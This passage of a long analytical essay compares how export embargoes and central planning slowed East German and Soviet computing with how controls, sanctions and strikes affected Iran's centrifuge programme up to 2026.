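The draft did not find that espionage helped most in industries that imported far less than their West German counterparts. That pattern would be expected if espionage mainly replaced goods that the embargo kept out. One possible reason is that stolen documents are more useful to a factory that can also import the equipment they describe.

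### What the spying cost

The spying itself was cheap. The last head of East Germany's foreign intelligence service told a parliamentary committee that its operating budget in the late 1980s was about 17.5 million East German marks and 13.5 million West German marks a year. Horst Vogel, who ran its science and technology section, estimated that the annual benefit had by then reached over 1.5 billion East German marks. Vogel had reason to give a high figure, but the draft's own estimate was higher still.

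Those budgets leave out what factories spent on using the information. Gustafson's five-to-one ratio for equipment the Soviet Union imported may not apply to stolen documents, but using them still required money for engineers, machinery and failed trials.

Espionage also displaced research. Industries that received more information later applied for fewer patents. The Stasi would have counted some of this as a benefit, and estimated that its work had saved the economy about 75 million marks in research and development. The historian Kristie Macrakis, whose work Glitz and Meyersson discuss, argues instead that East Germany's own innovation suffered as it put more resources into stealing technology, and that secrecy kept scientists from the open exchange they needed. Both views could be right if espionage raised productivity for some years but left the country less able to develop later improvements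 itself.

*The benefits of industrial espionage*, a summary from the Barcelona School of Economics, points out that East Germany was an unusual case. It had a planned economy and was under a broad embargo. Its government could pass a stolen document directly to a state company without worrying about competitors or patent lawsuits at home.

### The one-megabit chip

In 1977 the East German leadership learned that the country was up to nine years behind in microelectronics. It turned to industrial espionage and spent billions on research, according to *On the way to world class* (Marotz, 2014). In 1986 it commissioned a research centre in Dresden to develop a one-megabit memory chip with the optics company Carl Zeiss Jena (Heinz Nixdorf MuseumsForum, *Speicherbaustein U61000C*).

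That November, Wolfgang Biermann of Carl Zeiss Jena asked the Stasi for documents and samples of a one-megabit chip. According to Stasi files that Macrakis studied, sources delivered manufacturing information in May 1988, a memory chip in June and the technology for the one-megabit chip on 3 September. The last delivery came too late to affect the design. Nine days later, engineers presented the finished chip, the U61000, to the country's leader, Erich Honecker. Shortly before the ceremony, some employees had swapped the original chip for a similar part, and one of them kept the original.

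Toshiba had already been mass-producing one-megabit chips for two years. East Germany had been up to nine years behind, so a two-year lag was impressive. It was also well ahead of the Soviet Union, which was struggling to make 256-kilobit chips. But the Dresden centre made the U61000 only in small numbers. Marotz reports that each would have cost 100 times as much as its Western counterpart, and that Toshiba was already developing a four-megabit chip.

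Part of that cost probably came from low volume, which also held back yields in Soviet factories. Stolen samples and documents could help the engineers design a working chip but could not give them years of experience in mass production.

A military programme that needed a few hundred chips might have accepted the price, but East Germany wanted the one-megabit chip mainly to keep its machinery exports competitive. Its manufacturers were losing sales because their electronics were out of date, and buying Western components reduced their profits. Their customers could choose Western machines with cheaper and newer chips, and by the time Dresden could have produced the one-megabit chip in quantity, Toshiba would probably have been selling the next generation.

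According to the German newspaper Jungle World, the billions East Germany spent on developing the chip and training specialists gave the Dresden area an advantage after reunification. Technology companies invested there instead of hiring the engineers away, and the region became known as "Silicon Saxony". The specialists went on to build a chip industry, but in an open economy and after the embargo had ended.

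## Whether the embargo or the planned economy caused the Soviet lag

Comparing East and West does not separate the effects of the embargo from those of the planned economy, because the countries COCOM targeted had planned economies, while its members had market economies and could sell each other computers. The later success of Dresden's engineers does not show which had held them back either, since they left both the planned economy and the embargo at almost the same time, when Germany reunified in 1990.

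Narrower comparisons can separate the effects of the embargo and the planned economy a little. The Soviet Union bought one complete electronics factory and legally imported chemical plants for decades. Its engineers designed some computers of their own, and its allies built computers under the same embargo.

### A memory factory from Japan

In the 1970s the Soviet Union bought a turnkey factory from a Japanese company to make plated-wire memory, which stores data in a thin magnetic film on a grid of wires. This memory cost about a dollar a bit, while most other kinds cost pennies or less. But it kept its contents without power and withstood radiation, so it suited missiles and spacecraft. The Bucy Report had ranked turnkey factories as the most effective way to transfer technology, and this one came with enough documentation for Soviet engineers to build duplicates.

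The Japanese handed over the Yerevan plant in December 1976. Its rated capacity, set by the Soviet contract, was 120 million bits a year, more than that of the plated-wire plants in Japan. According to the CIA, the plant made fewer than 8 million bits, or about one megabyte of memory, in its first 18 months. That was less than 4.5 percent of the 180 million it could have made at full capacity.

The CIA blamed the poor quality of Soviet base metals, not the Japanese equipment. *Longer Leadtimes* (1984), a CIA study of plant the Soviet Union had bought legally, describes similar trouble with a Western production line for bearing parts, which broke down because the factory fed it inferior Soviet bronze. A Moscow institute spent several years trying to copy American oil-well pumps, but officials would not release the metals that made the originals durable because they were keeping nickel and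 other strategic metals mainly for defence.

Yerevan is only one plant, and 18 months is a short time to judge it. Most new factories start slowly, and a capacity higher than anything in Japan may never have been realistic. The Japanese company also stopped making plated-wire memory in the year of the handover, so it had little reason to keep improving the process. But these factors would more easily explain output at half of capacity than at a twentieth. The factory had the equipment and instructions but still depended on Soviet suppliers.

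### Chemical plants

Chemicals provide a longer record. Malcolm Hill and Philip Hanson surveyed 31 projects in which Soviet buyers ordered chemical plant from Western suppliers, and compared the time each stage took with the time it took in the West. The CIA reproduced their averages:

| Stage | Soviet Union (years) | West (years) |
|---|---|---|
| First inquiry to end of negotiations | 1.5 | 0.8 |
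| End of negotiations to first production | 5.2 | 2.3–3.0 |
| Total | 6.7 | 3.1–3.8 |

Soviet buyers started production about three to three and a half years later than Western buyers would have. They had not become faster over 20 years of dealing with the same firms.

Much of the delay came after the equipment arrived. Soviet enterprises paid very little interest on capital, so an idle machine cost them almost nothing. In 1979 inspectors visited 45 petrochemical complexes and found equipment lying unprotected at 24 of them. One chemical association received machinery worth 650,000 rubles in 1969, never installed it, and let it deteriorate beyond repair.

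Hanson used the fertiliser industry as a case study in *Trade and Technology in Soviet-Western Relations*. *Hard Then, Harder Now* summarises Hanson's work on chemicals as showing that the first wave of Western equipment led to continued dependence instead of self-sufficiency. Soviet managers were reluctant to work anything out for themselves. Some made British exporters rewrite an instruction to open a valve so that it told the operator to use both hands and turn the valve three times counterclockwise. After 20 years of imports, the Soviet machine-building industry had made only limited progress in producing specialised equipment for chemical plants.

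Dependence on imports can be a reasonable choice, however. A separate survey found that Soviet-developed chemical technology took an average of 15 years to reach normal production. The 6.7 years for imports measures the time to an earlier stage, but importing was still clearly faster. A planner who needed fertiliser soon had good reason to keep buying abroad, and Gustafson considers the resulting lag a logical outcome of quite rational decisions.

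Factories equipped with legal imports could produce large quantities of goods. The VAZ car plant, which Fiat equipped, made half of all Soviet passenger cars by 1975, and the Kama truck plant, built almost entirely with Western technology, came to supply nearly half of the country's heavy trucks. If the embargo on computers had ended, Soviet factories would probably have made many more of them. The chemical industry's experience suggests that they would then have had to import the next generation as well.

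### BESM-6 and Elbrus

The Science Museum in London, which owns a BESM-6, describes the machine as the last Soviet computer that could compete with a Western one, Control Data's CDC 6600. Lebedev's engineers got about a million operations a second out of some 60,000 fairly slow transistors, mainly through clever circuit design. But the BESM-6 went into production in 1968, four years after the first CDC 6600. A year later Control Data delivered the 7600, which it rated at 15 million instructions a second and later tried to sell to the Soviet weather service as the Cyber 76.

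Lebedev's institute spent the 1970s developing a successor, Elbrus. Its architecture resembled that of the American Burroughs B-6700, first delivered in 1970, but the designers did not simply copy it. *The institute of precision mechanics and computer technology and the El'brus family* credits the machines with various innovative features. The most ambitious let up to ten processors work independently on different tasks. According to a Soviet brochure, Elbrus-1 could carry out 1.5 million operations a second with one processor and 12 million with ten.

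In 1982 a source told the CIA that every Elbrus-1 he knew of had one processor, except one that had two. The CIA suspected that the institute had no operating system that could manage more. If so, customers were getting a computer only about 50 percent faster than the BESM-6, which was more than a decade older. Slow disks reduced its performance further. Reports mentioned Elbrus-2, which was meant to exceed 100 million operations a second, as early as 1977, but a Soviet scientist said in September 1983 that nobody had yet produced one.

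The first American commercial supercomputer, the Cray-1, reached a customer in 1976, and the CIA did not expect a Soviet one before 1985, which would put the Soviet Union at least nine years behind. The CIA thought the Soviets had built five to ten Elbrus computers a year since 1979, while Cray delivered an average of seven, so the number of machines built was not the problem. By the late 1980s Soviet institutes had about a dozen high-speed computer projects under way, but McHenry and Wolcott still found Soviet scientists "severely handicapped".

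The Soviet lag in the most powerful computers roughly doubled even though Soviet engineers were using their own designs. The embargo may still have contributed, because the designers had to use Soviet chips and disks, which might have been better if made with Western equipment. The growing lag is also an imperfect test of independent design, because by then the government had assigned most of its computer industry to copying IBM machines.

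### The allies

The Soviet Union's allies sometimes did better under the same restrictions. East Germany's ES-1040 was more compatible with IBM's software than the Soviet ES-1020. Bulgaria began making 200-megabyte disk drives in small numbers about six years after IBM, and the Soviet Union announced its own about four years after that.

The East German advantage was not in speed. Two computers of the next generation, both first delivered in 1979, show this:

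| | ES-1055 (East Germany) | ES-1045 (USSR) |
|---|---|---|
| Operations a second | 450,000 | 650,000 |
| Maximum main memory (megabytes) | 4 | 4 |
| Total data transfer (kilobytes a second) | 6,000 | 5,000 |

The CIA took these figures from Soviet-bloc literature and thought they were probably optimistic. If they are roughly right, the East German computer was slower but moved data faster. The East Germans' better reputation comes more from compatibility and workmanship than from specifications.

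All these countries had planned economies, and COCOM restricted sales to all of them, so neither fact can explain why some did better than others. The CIA reports do not explain it either. East Germany had inherited precision manufacturers such as Carl Zeiss, along with their skilled workers. Most of the other allies had licences for Western computer designs, so their engineers had worked with foreign suppliers. Poland's ES-1032 benefited from better components. The embargo may also have been less effective in countries with closer Western contacts.

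The Bulgarian disks suggest that local skill and specialisation could shorten the lag by about four years. They could not eliminate it, since East Germany's electronics industry remained far less productive than West Germany's. Comparing the two countries comes close to a natural experiment, because they shared an industrial tradition until 1945. But central planning and the embargo reached East Germany within a few years of each other, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

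### How planning slowed new technology

In 1985 the CIA listed organisational reasons for the Soviet lag in computers, most of which followed from how the state rewarded managers. A factory director earned bonuses by meeting output quotas on time. A new product meant stopping the line, retraining workers and finding new suppliers, any of which could cause the factory to miss its quota. Doing unusually well was also risky, because planners based each year's quota on the previous year's output. Quality suffered because a poor computer counted towards the quota as long as it passed inspection.

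The director of the Ivanovo machine tool plant took the risk in the early 1970s, when he began a long-term plan to make computer-controlled machine tools without getting all the required approvals. The plant became the most advanced of its kind in the country. But the CIA recounted in 1987 that the plant lost 2 million rubles in incentive funds in the late 1970s, its engineers and technicians lost 1,800 rubles each in bonuses, and half the staff left, even as officials praised the plant as a model for others.

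Research institutes and factories often belonged to different ministries. An institute could collect its bonus before its design went into production, so it had little reason to find out what the factory could make. Products sometimes had to be redesigned to suit a factory's equipment. Inventors applied for 180,000 certificates a year and received about 80,000, but industry used only about 24,000 of the inventions. Nine in ten of those never spread beyond one or two enterprises.

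Secrecy made this worse, because engineers on one project often did not know that another team had solved the same problem, especially if the technology had military uses. Officials also worried that computers would help opponents of the regime, so they restricted who could use them. In a survey of 300 design institutes, 85 percent copied their drawings by hand.

Customers had little power to demand anything better. When a mining company in Norilsk won approval for an automated accounting system, the supplier refused the job. Getting the supplier to accept took more than a year and an agreement between two ministries. Personal computers required parts from factories in 30 ministries. The Agat, the Soviet version of the Apple, was so expensive and unreliable that the country gave up mass-producing it. *A Chip in the Curtain* cites prices of $17,000 and $5,000 from two reports, both many times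 what comparable Western computers cost.

Two comparisons suggest that these problems mattered even where the embargo could do little. A 1979 study found that American and West German companies put about two-thirds of their inventions to use within two years, while Soviet enterprises put 23 percent to use. The Soviet inventions were domestic, so enterprises did not need a foreign seller's permission to use them. A single copy of a Western program was enough to supply the whole Soviet Union, yet the CIA estimated that the country was five to ten years behind in large software systems. The agency blamed low pay for programmers and a lack of contact with users, among other causes.

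Planning harmed some industries more than others. Soviet industry was good at welding and heavy electrical equipment. Gustafson attributes such successes to years of high priority, combined with demanding customers, competition between designers or clear measures of performance. The leadership could make up for the system's weaknesses in only a few industries at a time.

### What legal access might have changed

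None of this shows what Soviet chip factories would have achieved with normal access to Western suppliers. The best evidence that they would have done much better is the CIA's estimate that American equipment and processes might have increased their output tenfold. But Soviet microprocessor output was perhaps 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the non-communist world's, so a tenfold increase would still have left it 10 to 100 times smaller. On a logarithmic scale, that closes between a third and a half of the gap. The CIA's estimate is probably generous, because it assumes that American methods would have worked as well in Soviet factories as in American ones, and the Japanese methods did not work well in Yerevan.

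Smuggling was a poor replacement for this kind of access, because the maker didn't help install a smuggled machine, train its operators or find out why half the chips were failing. The CIA noted in 1984 that personal contact passes on technology more efficiently than documents do. In 1987 it listed Western export controls and the difficulty of absorbing foreign technology among the reasons the Soviets had failed to narrow Western leads.

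But Soviet officials often refused such help when it was available. In 1974 the Soviet Union bought IBM's Information Management System. The written instructions were incomplete because IBM expected to send staff to help customers. The Soviets turned them down, and the system never worked well. At the Kama truck plant, officials limited suppliers' visits and withheld drawings of the buildings where the equipment was to go. To save foreign currency, Soviet buyers usually ordered few or no spare parts. At one gold-mining operation, 25 of the 50 Western bulldozers stood idle for lack of parts.

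For high-priority imports, such as those for defence and energy, Soviet officials involved the future users more in negotiations, released foreign currency promptly and made sure that deliveries arrived on time. The CIA found that such projects usually absorbed imported technology quickly. The Soviet microelectronics industry specialised in military chips, so it would probably have made better use of Western suppliers than the chemical industry did. The best argument that the embargo mattered is that COCOM restricted equipment for one of the industries best able to absorb it.

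### Did copying make things worse?

Chris Miller blames the lag on the Soviet policy of copying American chips, and the CIA's estimates partly support him. Copying a chip took at least three years, which would account for at least half of the four- to six-year lag in microprocessors.

Those three years count as a loss only if Soviet engineers could have done better on their own. Elbrus suggests they often could not have. Copying may have kept most Soviet computers closer to the frontier than original designs would have, at least until the mid-1980s.

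Miller's argument is stronger over the long term. The CIA pointed out in 1984 that engineers who study an imported machine may understand what its designers did and still be unable to improve on it, because they have never designed one themselves. Outside experts concluded in the CIA's *The USSR Confronts the Information Revolution* (1987) that crash programmes to acquire and copy technology were by then of limited value, but they also thought the Soviet Union would miss even modest goals if it greatly reduced its dependence on Western technology.

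Copying was itself partly a result of the embargo and the planned economy. The embargo ruled out a licensed IBM factory, but it did not force the Soviet Union to choose IBM's design over that of ICL, which was willing to help. Planning encouraged the choice, because an official who followed a proven commercial design was less likely to be blamed for a failure. Gustafson found it hard to say whether Western restrictions or a Soviet wish for independence had done more to shape the country's computer strategy.

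### Dividing the lag

The chemical survey allows a rough estimate for mainframes. Even with legal access to Western technology, Soviet chemical plants started up about three years later than Western ones. If computer factories had taken as long to use an IBM licence, about three years of the seven- to eight-year lag in first deliveries would have remained. The embargo, together with the copying it encouraged, could account for four or five years at most. Two to four years is more likely, because IBM might not have licensed its newest design straight away and Soviet officials might have turned away its engineers.

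Ordinary users were about four years further behind, because the computers were scarce, unreliable and poor value. Western chip-making equipment would have eased the shortages, but most of these problems were domestic. The embargo therefore probably caused between a fifth and two-fifths of the total lag of 11 or 12 years, and the planned economy caused most of the rest. The embargo's share was probably larger in chip production, where equipment and suppliers' help mattered most, and much smaller in software. Gustafson's view that internal obstacles "dwarf" any embargo fits chemicals and software better than it fits chips.

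These figures are only informed guesses, partly because evidence from chemical plants may not apply to computer factories, and partly because the embargo and the planned economy each made the other's effects worse. Soviet engineers needed good computers to design chips and good chips to build computers, so a delay from either cause prolonged later ones. Factories supplied with bad metal also got little use out of good equipment, and bad equipment limited what good managers could achieve.

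When causes reinforce each other like this, the share of the harm attributed to each depends on which is removed first. Suppose a factory makes 100 working chips a day. Western equipment alone would raise that to 200, better management alone to 300, and both together to 1,000, so the factory's shortfall is 900 chips a day. If the embargo ends first, output rises by 100, and the embargo seems to cause 11 percent of the shortfall. If management improves first, ending the embargo adds 700 chips, or 78 percent of the shortfall.

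## Iran's centrifuges

Soviet computer makers were trying to match machines that kept improving. Iran's goal changed less, because enriched uranium is the same material whether a new centrifuge or an obsolete one produces it. Iran therefore had a better chance than the Soviet Union of getting what it wanted from a poor copy.

A gas centrifuge is a cylinder that spins uranium gas at very high speed. Natural uranium is about 0.7 percent U-235, the isotope that reactors and bombs need, and almost all the rest is U-238, which is slightly heavier. Spinning partly separates the two, but one machine changes the mixture so little that operators connect many into a cascade, which enriches the gas step by step. Most power reactors use uranium with 3 to 5 percent U-235, while weapons-grade usually means 90 percent. The separative work unit (SWU) measures the effort of separating the isotopes, and a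 centrifuge's output is measured in SWU per year. A machine rated at 4 SWU per year does as much separation as five rated at 0.8.

### From French uranium to Pakistani drawings

Iran first tried to buy enriched uranium and reactors from abroad. In 1974 it lent France's Atomic Energy Commission $1.18 billion to help build Eurodif, a multinational enrichment plant, and secured a tenth of the output, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Iran*. Germany's Siemens began building two reactors at Bushehr in 1975, for which Iran paid about $3 billion. In 1977 a French company signed a $2 billion contract for two more.

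After the 1979 revolution, Iran's new government itself ended much of the country's foreign nuclear cooperation, cancelling its agreements with Eurodif and withholding further payment for Bushehr. The refusals by foreign suppliers came later. When Iran demanded its share of Eurodif's uranium in 1991, France refused, citing sanctions. Germany declined to help finish Bushehr, and China withdrew from a 1992 agreement to build two smaller reactors. Iran got its loan back with interest but never received any uranium, and it has cited Eurodif as the reason it had to make its own.

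That cannot be the whole reason, because Iran was acquiring centrifuge technology before France refused. In the 1970s the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan stole designs from Urenco, a British-German-Dutch enrichment company, and Pakistan built its own machines from them. According to *Beyond the IR-1* (Voûte and Lincy, 2021), Khan passed Iran incomplete designs and parts for Pakistan's first model in the late 1980s. A fuller set, also covering the second model, followed in the mid-1990s.

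Iran has always said that it does not want a nuclear weapon. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, found that Iran had a coordinated weapons programme between 1999 and 2003 (Lincy and Milhollin, *Iran's Nuclear Timetable*, 2025).

### From one working machine to 18,000

Iranian engineers first tested a centrifuge successfully in the late 1990s, and Iran then decided to expand the programme. Around 2000 it began building an enrichment plant at Natanz, which it declared to the IAEA only after a dissident group exposed it in 2002. Work on cascades was delayed, partly because Iran agreed with Britain, France and Germany in late 2003 to suspend enrichment. The work resumed in early 2006.

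| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| Late 1980s | First designs and parts arrive |
| Late 1990s | First successful test of a centrifuge |
| March 2006 | First cascade of 164 machines, producing enriched uranium a month later |
| November 2007 | 18 cascades, or about 3,000 machines |
| November 2013 | More than 18,000 machines installed |

Iran took about 18 years to go from the first drawings to a working cascade, but only 20 months to expand from one cascade to 18. Soviet computer makers, by contrast, took much longer to supply ordinary users than to deliver a first machine. Expansion was easier at Natanz because it served one high-priority customer and could keep building the same machine.

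Iran also learned to make the parts. According to the IAEA, it imported about 2,000 components and some partly assembled units between 1985 and 2002. Khan's network then collapsed, inspectors began watching Natanz, and the United Nations imposed sanctions from 2006. Voûte and Lincy think these events may have contributed to Iran's decision to manufacture at home. James Lewis warns about this response to denial. In 2011 a UN panel listed critical items that Iran still could not make. Ten years later Voûte and Lincy judged that those items were probably no longer bottlenecks, although The Iran Primer's *Iran’s Centrifuges* cautions that the domestic versions may be of lower quality.

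Iran's claims about its factories may be unreliable. In 2018 it announced a plant that could make rotors, the spinning part, for up to 60 centrifuges of one advanced model a day. At that rate, the plant would have needed less than two months to make rotors for every centrifuge of that model installed at Iran's declared sites in May 2025. Either the plant ran far below its announced capacity or Iran has a large stock of centrifuges that inspectors have never counted.

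### How far behind were the machines?

The IR-1, Iran's first production model, is a copy of Pakistan's first. Iran claimed an output of 2 to 3 SWU a year, but production records show about 0.8. Some of Iran's claims for later models may use a different unit that makes the number 1.47 times larger, according to Iran Watch's *Iran's Centrifuges* (2025). Even if the IR-1 claim also used that unit, it would convert to 1.4 to 2 SWU, roughly double what the machine achieved.

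| Model | First tested with uranium | Estimated output (SWU a year) | Installed, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IR-1 | Late 1990s | 0.8 | 7,260 |
| IR-2m | 2009 | 4–5 | 7,060 |
| IR-4 | 2009 | 4–5 | 4,321 |
| IR-6 | 2013 | 6–10 | 3,256 |

The high figure for the IR-6 comes from Iran. Lincy and Milhollin use 6.6, which they infer from how Iran fed the output of one group of machines into another in 2022.

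The IR-1 descends from a Dutch design and the IR-2m from a German one, both of which Khan obtained in the 1970s. Iran's first full cascade of IR-1s produced enriched uranium in 2006, roughly 30 years later. The IR-2m began adding to the stockpile only in November 2020, after more than 40 years. These lags are four to six times the seven-year lag in Soviet mainframes. The IR-2m's lag overstates Iran's technical difficulties, because Iran had begun installing the machines at the main Natanz plant by February 2013 and the 2015 nuclear agreement then kept them out of production.

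By the time the IR-1 was running, Western enrichers had replaced the designs it was based on. They do not publish their machines' output, but outsiders estimate that Urenco's models of the 2000s produce tens of SWU a year. The only Iranian machine that would match them is the IR-9, with a claimed output of up to 50 SWU a year. Iran had installed one by May 2025, and it was not in production.

### Steel and carbon fibre

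More powerful centrifuges need stronger materials, which suppliers had placed under export controls. The IR-1 is mostly aluminium. Later models use carbon fibre, and the IR-2m also needs high-grade maraging steel, a very strong alloy that many countries cannot make well.

The shortages affected Iran's choice of machine from the start. In 2004 a contractor told the IAEA that Iran had simplified Pakistan's second model because its domestic manufacturing capacity was limited. That version never got beyond small tests. Iran then developed the IR-2m and the IR-4 side by side. The two are nearly identical, except that the IR-4 uses carbon fibre where the IR-2m uses steel. Iran seems to have developed both in case it ran out of one of these materials.

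For a long time, Iran did not have large numbers of either model. In 2013 it had more than 18,000 IR-1s but only about 1,000 IR-2ms, in six large cascades, and it was not enriching uranium with the IR-2ms. If it had been able to build IR-2ms instead of the IR-1s, its enrichment capacity would have been about five times as large.

Iran opened a carbon fibre plant in August 2011, but experts consulted by a UN panel thought its product unsuitable for centrifuges. King's College London's *Iran's second 'carbon fibre production plant' revealed* (2015) concludes that the next plant, which could make 150 tonnes a year, probably depended on imported raw material and that its fibre was better suited to missiles than to centrifuges. If the raw material was imported, the plant did not end Iran's reliance on foreign suppliers for carbon fibre production.

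Steel seems to have been the tighter limit on the IR-2m. Burkhard and Albright, in *Further Indications of Iran’s Renewed Interest in Maraging Steel*, noted that Iran had not made the machine for years and that observers suspected a steel shortage. In 2021 they saw signs that Iran was returning to the material. The IR-6, which Iran had described as all carbon fibre, now had some metal parts, and two Iranian researchers had translated a Western textbook on maraging steel. The translation is weak evidence, and Burkhard and Albright could not establish whether Iran had learned to make the right grade or found a foreign supplier.

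The later counts suggest that Iran managed one or the other. It had just over 1,000 IR-2ms installed in August 2021, nearly 2,700 in November 2022 and more than 7,000 in May 2025. Old stocks of parts could explain some of this sevenfold increase, but probably not all of it. Controls on materials evidently kept a better machine scarce for years, but not permanently.

### Why an obsolete machine was enough

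In May 2025, Iran's two largest enrichment plants, Natanz and the underground plant at Fordow, had a combined capacity of about 47,000 SWU a year, according to Lincy and Milhollin. IR-1s made up 44 percent of the machines in use there but provided only 12 percent of the capacity.

Iran's enrichment capacity was negligible by commercial standards, and no company selling reactor fuel could stay in business using IR-1 centrifuges. Eurodif, which used a different method, had a capacity of 10.8 million SWU a year, more than 200 times Iran's. Iran would have needed 13.5 million IR-1s to match it. About a tenth of IR-1s fail each year, so a plant with 18,000 of them has to replace about 1,800 annually.

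Producing material for a weapon takes far less enrichment capacity than supplying a nuclear power industry. Lincy and Milhollin estimate that 3,000 IR-2ms could produce enough material for one bomb in about four months, starting from natural uranium. About 15,000 IR-1s would have the same capacity, and by 2013 Iran had more than that. A government that wants the option of building a bomb can accept high running costs and constant breakdowns because it does not have to compete with Urenco on price.

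The IR-1 was also good enough for one civilian purpose, making fuel for a research reactor in Tehran. The reactor ran on uranium enriched to almost 20 percent, which Argentina had supplied in about 1993, and by 2009 the fuel had nearly run out. Foreign governments offered to exchange new fuel for some of Iran's low-enriched uranium, but the two sides could not agree on how much Iran should hand over at once. In February 2010 Iran began using IR-1s to enrich uranium to almost 20 percent. By late 2015 it had made 39 fuel assemblies for the reactor, so within a few years it had completely replaced the foreign supply using an obsolete machine.

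The age of the design did matter for secrecy. A plant with weaker centrifuges has to be larger to do the same work, which makes it easier to find and bomb. An IR-2m plant needs about a fifth of the space of an equivalent IR-1 plant. As satellites and bombs improved, plants became harder to hide and protect, so Iran had good reason to want better centrifuges.

### What the programme cost

Iran has not published a budget for enrichment, so outsiders know only part of the direct cost. In 2013 an Iranian official put the price of a carbon fibre plant at $500 million. A plant with the same capacity opened in 2015, but it probably served the missile programme as well as, or instead of, enrichment. The $3 billion for Bushehr and the loan to Eurodif came before the centrifuge programme and are not part of its cost.

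At $200 per SWU, around the market price in 2025, the entire enrichment capacity of Natanz and Fordow was worth a little over $9 million a year. The carbon fibre plant alone cost more than 50 times that. Iran could not have bought enrichment from France, but Russia agreed in 2005 to supply the fuel for Bushehr, Iran's only power reactor, so the reactor did not need Natanz.

Sanctions cost Iran far more than the machines did. Ali Vaez and Karim Sadjadpour estimated in 2013 that the nuclear programme had already cost the country well over $100 billion in lost foreign investment and oil revenue. The estimate excludes later losses, including those from the American sanctions reimposed in 2018, but it may include some losses that Iran's other disputes with the West would have caused anyway. Sanctions also reduced the return on the Bushehr reactor. Iran's atomic energy organisation said in 2019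 that the reactor saved $660 million worth of oil a year, but sanctions prevented Iran from exporting that oil as it had planned.

### How much did the controls delay?

Voûte and Lincy conclude that trade restrictions slowed Iran's centrifuge work but mattered less as Iran's own industry improved. They do not estimate how many years Iran lost.

The dates allow a rough guess at how long the controls delayed Iran. About 18 years passed between the first drawings and the first cascade, and the suspension agreed with the Europeans accounts for more than two of them. Buying centrifuges legally would also have taken time. Soviet buyers of Western chemical plants, who had the seller's help, took nearly seven years from first inquiry to first production. If Iran had taken about as long, about nine years remain. The controls do not account for all nine, because Iran was recovering from its war with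 Iraq and did not begin working on the IR-1 in earnest until the late 1990s. A delay of five to nine years seems reasonable for the first machines, including the time Iran lost because Khan's first delivery was incomplete. The shortage of materials then delayed the IR-2m by several more years.

The Bushehr nuclear plant is a reason to doubt even that estimate, because it had an official supplier and still took as long as the centrifuge programme, which relied on smugglers. In January 1995 Russia signed a contract to complete the plant's first reactor, which entered commercial operation in September 2013, more than 18 years later. The project was unusually difficult, though, since the Russians had to fit their own design into a half-finished German plant and check about 47,000 pieces of equipment.

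Sabotage had a smaller effect. The Stuxnet computer virus appears to have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 and early 2010, about as many as a plant with 10,000 IR-1s would lose in a normal year. An explosion wrecked a centrifuge assembly building at Natanz in July 2020, and a drone damaged a parts factory at Karaj in June 2021. By January 2022 Iran had moved production from Karaj to Isfahan. Each of these attacks probably delayed Iran by months.

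The 2015 agreement restricted Iran's centrifuge program more than sabotage did, and faster than export controls. It limited Iran to 5,060 operating IR-1s at Natanz, so most of its 18,000 centrifuges went into storage, and it allowed only research with the better models. Iran kept to the terms until 2019, a year after the United States withdrew. Export controls could make new machines hard to build, but only an agreement could get Iran to switch off the ones it had. Sanctions may have contributed to these limits by helping persuade Iran to negotiate.

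### The strikes of 2025 and 2026

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on the night of 21–22 June. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, calculated that the strikes put nearly 22,000 centrifuges out of action, according to Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025). That is almost every machine Iran had installed at its declared plants. The bombing also wrecked several centrifuge workshops and the plant at Isfahan that made the uranium gas.

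An Israeli ambassador said the strikes had killed at least 14 leading nuclear scientists. CSIS's *Damage to Iran's Nuclear Program* argues that such deaths can do profound harm, because experienced people know things about running centrifuges that nobody has written down. The Bucy Report considered this kind of know-how the most valuable. But Iran had been building it up for more than 25 years and was operating thousands of machines, so 14 people can hardly have held all of it.

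Five months after the war, Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso judged from satellite images in *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* that Iran could neither enrich uranium nor make centrifuges on a significant scale. They expected rebuilding to require many kinds of sanctioned imports, which had just become harder to get because UN sanctions returned in September 2025. The embargo may therefore matter more now than it did in 2024, when Iran had a working industry that needed a small, steady supply of foreign parts, because an industry that has lost its factories has to replace nearly everything at once.

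A second American and Israeli campaign began in March 2026, aimed mainly at Iran's leadership and conventional forces. The IAEA confirmed damage to the entrance buildings of the underground plant at Natanz. An analysis by the same institute, reported in the Jerusalem Post, found that the strikes did little new damage to enrichment sites and focused more on places where Iran might turn enriched uranium into a weapon. In August, Ynetnews' *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) described satellite images that showed no evidence of renewed enrichment and no clear sign that Iran was rebuilding its above-ground centrifuge factories.

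The loss of nearly all Iran's known centrifuges has barely changed American estimates of how soon it could build a bomb. Before June 2025 US intelligence agencies estimated that it would take nine months. Afterwards they raised the estimate to a year, and *US Intelligence Indicates Limited New Damage to Iran's Nuclear Program, Sources Say* (Slattery, Landay and Banco, 2026) reported that it was still a year in May 2026.

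When the bombing started, Iran's centrifuges had already enriched about 440 kilograms of uranium to 60 percent. Reaching that level takes more than 90 percent of the effort needed to make weapons-grade uranium. Experts believe most of the stockpile survived, much of it in tunnels at Isfahan. The Arms Control Association estimates that with this stockpile and about 100 advanced centrifuges, Iran could make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb within weeks, though turning it into a weapon would take longer.

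This also explains why experts seem to disagree about the strikes. Albright called them "very successful" in Iran International's *Top nuclear expert rejects claim Iran emerged stronger from war* (2026), while the physicist James Acton told reporters that Iran could probably produce a bomb in less than a year. Albright was describing the damage to Iran's nuclear industry. Acton was describing how quickly Iran could build a single weapon, which no longer requires much of that industry.

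The number of centrifuges Iran still has is uncertain. Iran stopped letting the IAEA monitor centrifuge production in early 2021, and it could use its stock of uninstalled components to rebuild, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Israeli intelligence believes that Iran moved thousands of centrifuges into tunnels at Pickaxe Mountain, near Natanz, in the autumn of 2025, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Moved Nuclear Centrifuges into Pickaxe Mountain, Israeli Intelligence Says* (2026). If so, most of them must have come from storage or uncounted production, since the June strikes had disabled nearly all the installed ones. It is unclear from the published claim whether they are old IR-1s from the 2013 fleet or new IR-6s, which would be much more useful.

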